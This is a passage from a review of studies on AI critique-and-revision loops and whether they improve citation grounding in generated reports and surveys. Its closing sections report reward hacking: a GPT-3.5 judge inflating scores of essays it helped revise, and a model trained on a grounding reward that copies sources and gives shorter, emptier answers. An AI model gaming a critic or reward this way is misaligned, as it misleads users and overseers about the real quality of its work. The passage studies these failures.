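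Giving models tools for editing files didn't help. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% when it could read and write files and run code. This suggests that having the tools isn't enough to make models patch carefully, but it isn't a direct test, because the models often used the tools to write out whole files and most of the tasks required far more change than correcting a claim. Laban and colleagues found that models were better at local changes than at reorganizing the whole document.

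The newest models do better, at least on a different kind of work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write projects of code and a short paper, then revise them twice using a grader's comments. The models worked on separate files and could leave any of them unchanged. Across 147 runs, the average score rose from 59% to 76%. In 30 runs, at least one revision scored below the first version, and in 16 the final version did.

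Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 92% to 95% and GPT-6 Sol from 89% to 93%. Most of these gains didn't depend on feedback. When both models revised without it, other models graded their final work only about a point lower than when they revised with it. Revising with feedback also broke some working projects. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the writer, 17 of 21 projects ran at first, but only 12 did after two revisions.

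### Confining the edits

The most direct safeguard is to have software apply the edits. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises scientific papers this way. The model quotes the exact text of each passage to be changed and supplies a replacement. The researchers chose this method because the model tended to shorten papers drastically when it had to write out the whole text. The software also blocks edits to the tables of results.

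People with training in machine learning compared 364 revised papers with the originals, and in 79% of cases at least two of the three raters preferred the revision. This shows that a system can improve a long text through local edits. But the raters judged overall quality and weren't asked to look for new errors, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have introduced some. Their ablations removed the rubric and the search for better versions but kept the local editing, so they don't isolate its effect.

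None of these studies compares software-enforced patches with regeneration on the same cited reports, so the case for patching rests mainly on how it works. A passage that the software doesn't touch can't lose its citation, though a replacement passage can still contain a false claim or a bad link.

### Challenging each criticism first

A system can also try to discard bad criticism before it leads to an edit. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spark-to-Paper*, describe a system, released in August, that plans, writes and reviews research papers. Several separate reviews look for faults, and each criticism has to quote the passage it concerns. The system then tries to refute the criticism in three ways:

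1. It checks whether the fault is really there.
2. It checks whether another part of the paper already deals with it.
3. It checks whether the criticism falls outside the paper's stated scope.

Only criticisms that survive go to the reviser. After a revision, the system reruns automatic checks for problems such as broken citations. It allows at most seven cycles of experiment, critique and revision. If the evidence still doesn't support the paper's aim, it writes a failure report and starts again with another idea.

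The researchers planted 36 faults, including unsupported claims, in the source material and counted how many the system detected as they added each layer of checking.

| Version | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Single draft | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| With automatic and model-based checks | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| With self-review as well | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| With the separate reviews and refutation as well | 33 of 36 (92%) |

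The first set of checks made by far the biggest difference. The last layer found only four more faults, a gain that could be partly due to chance. In a separate test, human raters judged 42 of 57 criticisms from the reviews (74%) to be valid. The benefit of refutation is unproven because Qian and colleagues didn't compare these reviews with ones that skip the refutation step or measure how many harmful edits the step prevented.

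Refutation is still sensible when false alarms are common. In the earlier arithmetic, if it removed half of the weak critic's false alarms and a tenth of its correct criticisms, the break-even point would fall from about 24% to about 15%.

### Comparing with the old version and rolling back

Some losses are easy to find by comparing the two versions. Software can list every link, number and name missing from the new one, then ask the model to restore each one or explain why it was removed. Even a simple check for lost citations, like the one in SourceMinds, would have caught the 68% of Perplexity's revised reports that had no citations.

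A revision that changes a claim needs closer comparison with the earlier draft. The rules in *Paper Pilot* (2026) reject a revision if it adds content that the system can't trace to evidence, changes the meaning of a result or presents an assumption as fact. Removing an uncertainty label also requires approval from the person responsible for the manuscript. The system has to check any new claim or citation again.

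*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a complete system that makes this kind of comparison. The system proposes local edits to an AI-written paper, compares each one with the original manuscript and the experiment records, and keeps only those the records support. The researchers scored papers on six weaknesses, such as repeating earlier sections or listing citations without relating them to other work. After revision, the remaining gap between AI-written and human-written papers was 63% smaller than with the best alternative method. A model simply told to improve on the six measures overcorrected. The result is encouraging, but the measures cover how the parts of a paper fit together, not whether sources support its claims.

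Finally, the system can keep the old version and return to it if the new one is worse, as FactCorrector does. Sabharwal and colleagues didn't test this, but we can estimate the benefit from their results. In the second round of gap feedback, 21 of GPT-4.1's reports gained an average of 8.20 points and 27 lost an average of 15.59. Keeping the higher-scoring version of each report would have turned the overall average loss of 4.97 points into a gain of about 3.4. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain would have risen from 1.34 points to about 5.1.

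A real system would do worse, because it couldn't consult the rubric and its own judge would make mistakes. Alexander had the same grader score each final project three times and found that about half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than the variation among the grader's scores for the same project. A system that picked the higher-scoring version would therefore sometimes choose one that scored higher only by chance.

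Rolling back the whole report also discards its good edits. With patches, the system can reject one change and keep the others, and it can check each changed passage against its sources instead of relying on a single overall score, which may not reflect a serious error. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and only one, the use of simulated data, lowered the score substantially.

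## Complete pipelines with and without a review stage

The experiments on rewriting followed individual reports from one draft to the next. Developers usually ask the broader question of whether a system writes better reports with a review stage than without one. Some never test this; SourceMinds, for example, had no ablation. Those who do test it rarely meet the conditions for crediting the review with better grounding.

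### What a fair test needs

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* separates three questions that studies of self-correction often mix up:

1. Can a model improve its own best first answer with no outside help?
2. Can it do so with outside information?
3. Is the final result better than what other methods produce?

For the first two questions, the model needs good instructions and all the information available to the correction stage when it writes the first answer. For the third question, the first answer can be weak, but the comparison needs a strong competitor that uses about as much computation.

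Many of the positive results in the survey don't meet these conditions. For some tasks, Self-Refine's prompt for the first answer contained mismatched instructions or examples with wrong labels, while its correction prompts were sound. RARR used web search only for corrections, so its results can show that the corrected text is better than other systems' text, but not that correction improves a draft written with search results.

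Searching during a review can be fair, though. A reviewer can look up a particular claim only once the draft contains it, and the survey lists this kind of check as a case where correction with outside information is likely to work. A suitable control would be a writer that gets the same number of extra searches before it drafts.

For cited reports, a fair test needs

- the same writer and the same evidence with and without the review,
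- a prompt for the first draft that includes every requirement the reviewer will enforce,
- equal computing cost,
- a judge that took no part in the review, and
- separate scores for grounding and for the quality of the writing.

The survey's checklist covers most of the first three. The last two matter more for reports than for maths problems, because a report has no answer key and a model judging it may reward fluent text.

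Developers seldom control for cost, even though a review stage can easily double it. The same money would pay for a second independent draft, and a model could then pick the better of the two. Suppose the scores of independent drafts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model's ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with those scores. Picking the better of two drafts then raises the expected score by

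$$\frac{\rho\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\rho\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 5$ points and $\rho = 0.6$, the gain is about 1.7 points. Picking the best of four drafts gains about 3.1 points. A review stage that uses as much compute as three extra drafts would have to add more than that to be worth running, at least on this measure.

### When a judge prefers the later drafts

*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes market research reports from a database of Amazon orders. One agent queries the database up to eight times. A second writes a report with charts. A third looks at images of the finished pages, scores them out of ten for clarity and layout, and suggests changes. The writer revises until both scores reach ten or it has produced four versions. All three agents use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

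The first versions averaged about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and the scores rose with each round. Koshkin and colleagues realized that the increase might reflect only a bias in the reviewer toward revised versions. They had a model compare two versions of the same report without indicating which came later. Over 20 reports, it consistently chose the later version. The researchers also looked through the reports and agreed.

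This is reasonable evidence that the reports became more readable, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate. The reviewer receives the pages but not the query results, so it can't check whether a sales figure matches the database. Suppose the database shows that sales rose by 12%, but the first draft says 21%. The reviewer recommends larger charts and more detailed recommendations. The next version makes both changes and adds a recommendation based on the wrong figure, yet a judge will probably rate it higher. The first drafts also tended to be too short and to leave out findings, so the judge may have rated the later versions higher just because they were longer.

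Koshkin and colleagues compared the model's preferences with human scores for 20 final reports and found a correlation of 0.6 with the average of two reviewers. But this test compared different finished reports, not successive drafts of one report. The reviewers rated qualities such as clarity, balance and whether the report's data supported its conclusions, and a report can score well on all of these even if its data are wrong.

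### IterSurvey and SurveyG

In IterSurvey, the system by Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer reads the whole draft and then criticises one section at a time, and a refiner rewrites that section. They go through the survey twice. The reviewer comments on clarity, terminology, style and how well the section fits with the sections around it. The paper's description of this stage doesn't mention comparing claims with the cited papers.

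Even so, with GPT-4o-mini on five topics, citation recall rose from 0.71 without the review stage to 0.77 with it. Precision hardly changed (0.64 without, 0.65 with), and ratings out of 5 for coverage, relevance and structure rose by 0.13 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that critique and revision help fill gaps in the evidence and remove unsupported claims.

Recall could also have risen because the refiner cut or merged sentences that had no citation, which raises the share of supported sentences without improving the support for any claim. The refiner may also have made sentences clearer, and so easier for an entailment check to match with a source. Without the number of claims before and after the review, we can't tell which of these happened.

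The rise could also be due to chance. The standard deviations were 0.08 without the review and 0.04 with it. If they describe variation between topics, and we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the difference of 0.06 is about 1.5 standard errors. On the larger set of 20 topics, the complete system scored 0.70, slightly below the score of the version without a review on the five topics. The choice of topics therefore seems to affect recall about as much as the review does.

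SurveyG's reviewer can bring in new evidence. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing agent that drafts each subsection and an evaluation agent that criticises it and proposes search queries. The system uses those queries to retrieve more papers, and the writing agent revises the subsection, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini wrote the surveys and GPT-4o scored them out of 100.

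| Criterion | Without the evaluation agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Structure | 85.6 | 88.5 |
| Relevance | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| Synthesis | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Critical analysis | 87.2 | 90.5 |

Every score was higher with the evaluation agent. But the full system also retrieved more papers, so the gains could come from the extra reading rather than the criticism. A version that ran the same number of extra searches before drafting would help separate the two effects. The ablation also has no citation scores, so it can't show whether the sources supported more of the text when the agent was included.

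Another test varied the maximum number of rounds. The average score for structure, synthesis and critical analysis rose from 82.5 with one round to 90.6 with three, and more rounds added less than 0.2. The version with no evaluation agent averaged 87.2 on the same three criteria. Together, the two tests imply that one round of feedback is worse than none. The set-ups may have differed, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the rise from one round to three is weak evidence that repeated review helps.

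Nguyen and colleagues report that the complete SurveyG system had a citation recall of 91.4% and a precision of 77.8%, compared with 82.25% and 77.41% for AutoSurvey. The AutoSurvey figures are identical to those in its own paper, where Claude 3 Haiku wrote the surveys, so the two systems probably didn't use the same model for writing. Even if they did, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the review.

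### DeepSurvey's refinement stage

DeepSurvey gives its reviewer much more evidence. A planning agent looks at the draft, the outline and the revision history, then decides which tools to use. Some fetch notes and passages from the papers, one reviews the text and another revises it. The system works on subsections, sections and the whole survey, and checks claims against their citations at the subsection level.

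In the September 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues repeated their ablations with a newer model, MiMo-V2.5. They compared the full system with a version without refinement and a version that replaced the planner with a simple review-and-revise loop.

| Version | Content score (out of 10) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 7.89 | 0.613 | 0.537 |
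| Simple loop | 8.15 | 0.591 | 0.511 |
| Planned refinement | 8.34 | 0.630 | 0.569 |

The simple loop shows why grounding needs its own score. It improved the content score, but both citation scores were lower than with no refinement, so it would have looked like a success if only content had been measured.

Planned refinement improved all three scores, though the citation gains were small. Across DeepSurvey's runs, the standard deviation was about 0.047 for recall and 0.050 for precision. The gains of 0.017 and 0.032 are smaller than these deviations, as are the simple loop's losses. Averaging over several runs makes the comparison more precise, but these differences could still easily be noise. The 0.46 rise in the content score is much more convincing, because that score varied by no more than about 0.18.

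The citations had plenty of room to improve, but refinement only reduced the share of cited claims without support from 39% to 37%, even though the reviser could consult the papers. The system already checks each paragraph's citations during drafting, so the errors left for refinement may mostly be ones that the earlier check missed. The same model also writes, reviews and judges the surveys, including whether sources support the claims, so it may accept the same bad citations at every stage. DeepSurvey stayed ahead of rival systems when Yang and colleagues used judges from other model families, but they don't report the refinement ablation with those judges.

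Removing refinement lowered scores most for novelty and insight (from 7.87 to 6.95), organization, clarity and suggestions for future research. Yang and colleagues describe refinement as polishing the survey rather than transforming it. In an experiment with the older MiMo-V2-Flash, removing all refinement lowered the writing score by 0.50 and the depth score by 0.59. The core score, which covers synthesis, organization, comprehensiveness and relevance, rose by 0.02.

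Yang and colleagues also had models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families rate drafts before and after refinement. Ratings rose for coherence and readability, and rose most for critical analysis and academic rigor. The rigor rating covers whether the text qualifies its claims and supports them with citations. A judge can rate this without opening the cited papers, so the rating isn't a substitute for checking them.

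### Repairs from identical drafts

Xu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the four survey systems. They took the drafts that DAS had produced for 30 topics just before its review stage, then applied different kinds of repair to the same drafts. This kept chance differences between first drafts from affecting the comparison.

The DAS reviewer reads one subsection at a time, along with the plan for its paragraphs and the claims and citations each paragraph should contain. It looks for irrelevant material, weak arguments, repetition and poor support for the main claims. In the full system, it can accept the subsection, edit a paragraph, replan and rewrite a paragraph, or replan the whole subsection. The other versions allow only one kind of repair. Qwen3.5-397B wrote the surveys.

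| Repair allowed | Citation quality | Organization and coverage | Argument | Subsections passed | Tokens for review (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 4.06 | 4.12 | – | 0 |
| Edit paragraphs | 3.84 | 4.11 | 4.24 | 58% | 0.95 |
| Replan paragraphs | 3.87 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 54% | 0.96 |
| Replan subsections | 3.81 | 4.13 | 4.23 | 45% | 2.57 |
| Reviewer chooses | 3.85 | 4.22 | 4.28 | 75% | 0.79 |

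The first three columns of scores are out of 5. With the full review, organization and argument each rose by 0.16. Citation quality rose by 0.04, entirely because citations were spread more evenly over the papers. The citation support score fell from 4.03 to 4.00.

This is the clearest sign in these ablations that a review can improve a text without improving its grounding. It isn't conclusive, because the citation support score may be too coarse to detect a modest effect. The reviewer's evidence may also limit which errors it can find. The reviewer can detect when a paragraph departs from its planned claims and citations, but if the plan misreports a paper, the text will match the plan and the reviewer will probably miss the error.

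Some of the other gains may be less reliable than they look. The rating for organization rose from 4.07 to 4.37, although the reviewer works within subsections and can't move a section or change the survey's outline. Better paragraphs may have led the judge to rate even the unchanged parts of the survey more highly. A Qwen3.5 model was the main judge as well as the writer.

The share of subsections that passed the review is also a poor guide to quality. The variant that replanned paragraphs scored best on citation quality and argument, but only 54% of its subsections passed, compared with 75% for the full system. The reviewer's standards evidently differ from the judge's. For the quarter of the full system's subsections that never passed, DAS kept the latest version that had no formatting or citation-identifier errors.

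Xu and colleagues measured how many tokens the review used, which many studies don't, but they didn't try using the same number in another way, so we don't know whether 0.79 million extra tokens of reading or drafting would have helped as much. Replanning whole subsections used more than three times as many tokens as the full system and produced lower scores on all three measures, so using more tokens on review doesn't guarantee a better survey.

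### Microsoft's Critique

The survey systems are research projects, but Microsoft has tested a review stage in a commercial product. In March, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced Critique, a new default mode for the deep research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One model plans the research, searches and writes a draft, then a second model reviews the draft and produces an improved report. The system combines models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the announcement doesn't specify which company's model drafts and which reviews.

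The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. Microsoft says this review doesn't turn the reviewer into a second author. But the reviewer writes the final version, which may therefore include a good deal of the reviewer's own work.

Microsoft compared Critique with the single-model version of the same agent on all 100 DRACO tasks, running each task five times with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The score for breadth and depth of analysis rose by 3.33, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. Citation quality also rose significantly, but by less than the other three. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not for academic or "needle in a haystack" questions, where scores varied a lot.

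The DRACO results are good evidence that the second model made the reports more complete, but they show little about whether it made them better grounded. Microsoft takes the gain in factual accuracy as a sign that Critique challenges weak claims and makes the report more precise. The gain can't establish that, because DRACO's accuracy criteria mostly reward expected facts, so a reviewer can raise the score by adding missing facts without correcting anything. DRACO's citation score also doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the claims.

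The announcement also advertises a 13.88% improvement, but this compares Critique with Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Critique leads by 7.0 points, which is 13.88% of Perplexity's score of about 50%. The two products differ in their search tools, models and prompts as well as in the review. If the gains on the four axes are in points out of 100, the review can't have added much more than three points to the overall score. More than half of the lead would then come from other differences between the products.

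The improvement over the single-model version could come from reviewing the draft or from involving a second model with different knowledge. To separate these explanations, Microsoft would need to test a version in which the drafting model reviews its own work, and another in which the reviewing model writes the whole report alone. If the reviewing model was the better writer, it might have done just as well without the first model's draft.

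The announcement doesn't report a control that uses equal computing either. Microsoft already has most of what such a test would need. The same release introduced Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report and a third model summarizes where the two agree and differ. A natural test would compare Critique with choosing the better of Council's two reports, but the announcement gives no DRACO scores for Council.

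### Revising the draft while searching

Most of these systems finish their main research before the review begins. Han and Lee (2025), in *Deep researcher with test-time diffusion*, describe a Google system that revises its report throughout the research. The name comes from diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Here the "noise" is a rough early draft, and search results are used to clean it up:

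1. The system writes a research plan and a preliminary draft from the user's question.
2. A model reads the plan, the current draft and the earlier questions and answers, then writes the next search question.
3. The system searches for documents and condenses them into an answer.
4. A model uses the answer to revise the draft, either adding details or checking something the draft already contains.
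5. The system returns to step 2 until the search is complete.
6. A final agent writes the report from all the answers and revisions.

A second method, called self-evolution, works on the individual steps. To answer a search query, for example, the system produces several versions of the answer. A model scores each on qualities such as helpfulness and comprehensiveness and explains how to improve it. The system then revises the versions, possibly several times, and merges them into one.

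Han and Lee added these methods to Google's system one at a time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, and compared each version with OpenAI's deep research agent on DeepConsult, a set of questions that call for long reports. The basic version, which searches repeatedly and then writes the report once, did worse than OpenAI's agent. Adding self-evolution brought the system's win rate to 59.8%, and adding the evolving draft as well brought it to 74.5%.

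The last step is a better test of revision than most, because the version without an evolving draft also searches repeatedly before it writes. The gain still has at least two possible sources. The draft may lead to better search questions by showing what is missing, as DualGraph's knowledge graph does, or the revisions may improve the text itself. One way to distinguish these effects would be to let the draft guide the searches, then discard it and write the final report from the answers alone.

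The full system also beat OpenAI's agent by 7.7% and 1.7% on two sets of difficult questions with short, checkable answers. This suggests that the method helps the system find correct information, which can't be determined from a preference between two long reports. But correct short answers don't guarantee that the citations in a long report support its claims. The final agent writes from condensed answers, so it could attach a source to the wrong sentence, and this wouldn't show up in a win rate.

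Han and Lee report that their system produces better reports than OpenAI's agent in the same amount of time. That comparison helps someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the review. A fair test of the review would give the version without the evolving draft the same total computation, perhaps for more searches or several complete reports.

According to Google's product page *Gemini Deep Research*, the consumer agent looks for key themes and inconsistencies in what it has found and critiques its own work in several passes "to enhance clarity and detail". This description doesn't mention checking citations. Adding detail may even make grounding harder, because each new claim needs its own support. Despite this self-critique, Singha Roy and colleagues found frequent overstatement in the agent's reports.

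### The comparisons side by side

None of these tests compares the review with another use of the same amount of computation, so the table's last column lists only the other missing controls.

| System | Reviewer's evidence | What improved | What was not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRGen | Images of the report's pages | A model preferred later drafts | Length of the drafts; no score for accuracy |
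| IterSurvey | The whole draft | Citation recall, by 0.06; content ratings | Number of claims; only five topics |
| SurveyG | The draft, plus papers from new searches | All five content ratings, by 2.5 to 3.9 points out of 100 | Extra retrieval; no citation scores in the ablation |
| DeepSurvey | Notes and passages from the papers | Content score, by 0.46; citation gains within normal variation | The writer's own model as judge |
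| Deep Academic Survey | Plans listing each paragraph's claims and citations | Organization and argument, by 0.16 each; not citation support | A judge from the writer's model family; a coarse citation score |
| Microsoft's Critique | The draft and, apparently, its existing sources | All four DRACO axes | Benefit of a second model; support for individual claims |
| Google's diffusion researcher | Answers from new searches | Win rate against OpenAI's agent, from 59.8% to 74.5% | Better searches as opposed to better revision; no citation-support score |

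## Training models to criticise and revise

The critics in most of those pipelines are general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers can also train the critic to find more faults, or use its verdicts to train the writer so that first drafts contain fewer faults and need less review. But over thousands of training examples, the writer may learn which bad claims the critic accepts.

### Critics for human readers

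The first trained critics helped people check a model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on summaries and on critiques written by people. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws when they could read the model's critiques.

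The models could also recognise some flaws that their critiques didn't name. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to name the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. This matters for oversight because a person can do little to check a verdict unless the critique names the flaw. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT that had the opposite problem. It helped people find errors but also reported some that didn't exist.

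These models are now very old, and much of the later work gives the criticism to another model instead of a person. This makes the critic's mistakes harder to notice, because a training procedure acts on every judgement.

### How FENCE trains a critic and a writer

FENCE is a critic that Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained from Llama3-8B:

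1. They collected public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.
2. A larger model, Llama3-70B, read each claim and document, wrote a critique and gave its own verdict. They kept the example only if the verdict matched the human label.
3. The larger model also looked for new documents about each claim, using a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts. Again, its verdict had to match the label.
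4. The small model learned to write both the critique and the verdict.

On a benchmark of ten datasets, the small model's balanced accuracy was 66.4% before training. It rose to 71.8% after training on the labels alone, 73.7% with critiques added and 74.7% with the new documents as well, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. The critiques may account for only part of the gain from 71.8% to 73.7%, because the matching rule in step 2 also discarded examples with doubtful labels.

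The second half of the method trains a writer model, which in these tests wrote short biographies from memory. For each person, the writer produces several biographies and FENCE checks every claim in them. If a claim fails, the system asks the writer whether the claim is true, without showing it any source. If the writer answers "unknown", the system deletes the claim. Otherwise the writer corrects it using FENCE's critique. One draft called Ted Thompson a football coach and gave a wrong date of birth. The revision changed "coach" to "player and executive" and left out the date.

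The deletion rule follows earlier research suggesting that a model trained to state facts it barely knows will guess more often. The rule would be a poor one for a cited report, where the writer should use facts it has only just read.

FENCE then scores all the original and revised biographies by their share of correct claims. The writer first learns to imitate the best ones. It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts. For a prompt $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a lower-scoring text $y_l$, training increases

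$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the writer produces the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The expression grows as the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to its starting point, than the other one.

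### Fewer errors or fewer claims

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims in biographies of 100 people, for writers based on Llama3-8B.

| Training | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 51.0% |
| Prefer drafts that untrained Llama3 scores higher | 18.77 | 13.34 | 58.5% |
| Prefer drafts that FENCE scores higher | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.9% |
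| Also correct the errors | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.4% |
| Correct familiar facts, delete unfamiliar ones | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.4% |

After the full training, the writer made 11% fewer claims, but the number of correct claims rose by 2.6. Most of the gain in the share of correct claims came from making fewer errors. Removing 6.4 errors without adding any correct claims would have raised the share to 62.3%, which accounts for 11 of the 14 points. With the older Llama2-7B, the number of correct claims barely changed (10.70 to 10.84) while errors fell from 17.04 to 8.72, so that writer improved mostly by leaving out errors.

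With Llama3, preferring the better of the writer's own drafts, as scored by an ordinary model, added 7.5 points. That was about half of the total improvement, and it needed neither a trained critic nor any revision. FENCE added 2.4 points, some of which may come from its extra search tools. Correcting the drafts added 3.5 points, and the deletion rule added 1.0.

After training, the writer also wrote more about famous people and less about obscure ones, and it more often declined to write about obscure people at all. The averages don't show this shift. The share of correct claims still rose at every level of fame, so the shift doesn't explain the whole gain.

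### One model in three roles

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Alibaba that, unlike FENCE, needs no human labels. A single model answers questions from supplied documents and checks its own answers, but it is given different information for each role.

| Role | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The question and the documents | An answer |
| Proposer | The Solver's answer | Questions about the answer's figures |
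| Checker | The Proposer's questions and the documents | Its own figures |

As in Chain-of-Verification, the model checks the answer without seeing the draft. Here the Checker also has the documents, and the result becomes a training signal. Let $a_i$ be a figure in the answer and $\hat a_i$ the figure that the Checker finds most often over several attempts. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a_i \text{ for every } i,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

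Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward outputs more likely. It trains the Solver's and the Checker's outputs together.

The Proposer's prompt covers only numbers. In a sample answer about a form of parkinsonism on Guadeloupe, the Solver wrote that 78% of patients had a particular sleep disorder, and the Proposer asked what the percentage was. The answer also linked the disease to eating soursop, a tropical fruit. Because this claim had no number, the process did not check it.

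Training raised Llama3.1-8B's score on FACTS Grounding, a test of whether a document fully supports an answer, from 57.1% to 85.2% with biomedical training questions and to 80.1% with general ones. On two other sets of tests, the average rose from 55.2% to about 75%. The judge was a large Qwen model that was not used in the training. But Li and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average on the evaluation tests, which inflates the scores somewhat. Llama3.1-8B also had a lot of room to improve, since GLM-4-9B-Chat, a model of similar size, scored 73.1% on the second group of tests without this training, according to a public leaderboard.

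The reward also discourages detail. If each figure has a 95% chance of matching, an answer with three figures avoids the penalty 86% of the time, but an answer with 20 figures avoids it only 36% of the time. The Proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, especially when the Checker was also learning. Telling it to ask at least three slowed the decline. It's unclear from the question count whether the answers contained fewer numbers or the Proposer just skipped some. Li and colleagues also don't report the number of supported claims per answer, so it's harder to tell than with FENCE whether the claims got better or there were just fewer of them.

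### Training report writers on citation support

Several groups have applied reinforcement learning to agents that write full reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained one based on Qwen3-8B. They start from documents rather than from a question, splitting a topic into narrower and narrower questions that the documents can answer. A model then writes a research question and its rubric from the result, so each factual criterion has known evidence behind it. The reward for a report $y$ is

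$$R(y) = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}},$$

where $R_{\text{cite}}$ scores the citations claim by claim. The table shows results on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, with the open agent DR Tulu for comparison.

| Agent | Rubric score | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 42.8 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
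| DeepRubric, after imitating examples | 78.4 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 86.4 | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Training clearly improved the citations, but most of the gain came before the citation reward, $R_{\text{cite}}$, was used. Imitating GPT-5.1's work on 200 questions raised citation precision by 30 points and recall by 21. Reinforcement learning then added 8 points to precision and 11 to recall. The main ablation changes how the rubrics are made and keeps the rest of the reward fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on $R_{\text{cite}}$.

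DR Tulu's last 900 training steps raised its rubric score by almost five points, while both citation scores fell by about two. The drop is small, but it fits the pattern in the revision experiments, where reports gained content but their claims became less well supported.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their rubrics help a judge detect false statements. They replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The judge preferred the original report 94% of the time with their rubrics, compared with 87% when it used rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results. This is reassuring, but a reward that misses 6% of reports with three to five errors would probably miss a single error much more often.

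Other systems reward citations by different criteria, or not at all. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) compares a paragraph's citations with a reference set, gives a score of zero if any is invented, and allows at most 12 per paragraph. These rules discourage invented and excessive citations but don't test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. *O-Researcher* (2026) rewards overall quality, tool use and format. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds citation-aware criteria to the reward for a search agent. Its 30-billion-parameter version scored 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but that score measures report quality, not grounding.

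### Satisfying the critic without better evidence

A model can learn to please a critic even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both writer and judge for 23 college application essays over five rounds of revision. Human raters scored the essays with the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of one essay. The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

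A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human raters'. The gap also became insignificant when the writer and the first judge saw different amounts of the history. The shared history therefore seems to be the main cause, rather than how GPT-3.5 scores essays in general. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Both models are old and the essays cited nothing, but the result is a good reason to distrust a loop like MaRGen's, which runs until its own reviewer gives full marks.

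Training makes the problem worse, because the writer's habits change permanently. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the most obvious reward for grounding, the share of sentences that the sources support. A sentence copied from a source is nearly always supported. If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences with support, $s_a$ the share for sentences the model writes itself, and $q$ the proportion copied, then

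$$R = s_a + q\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of the others. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises the reward from 90% to 96%, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways, mainly with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

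| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
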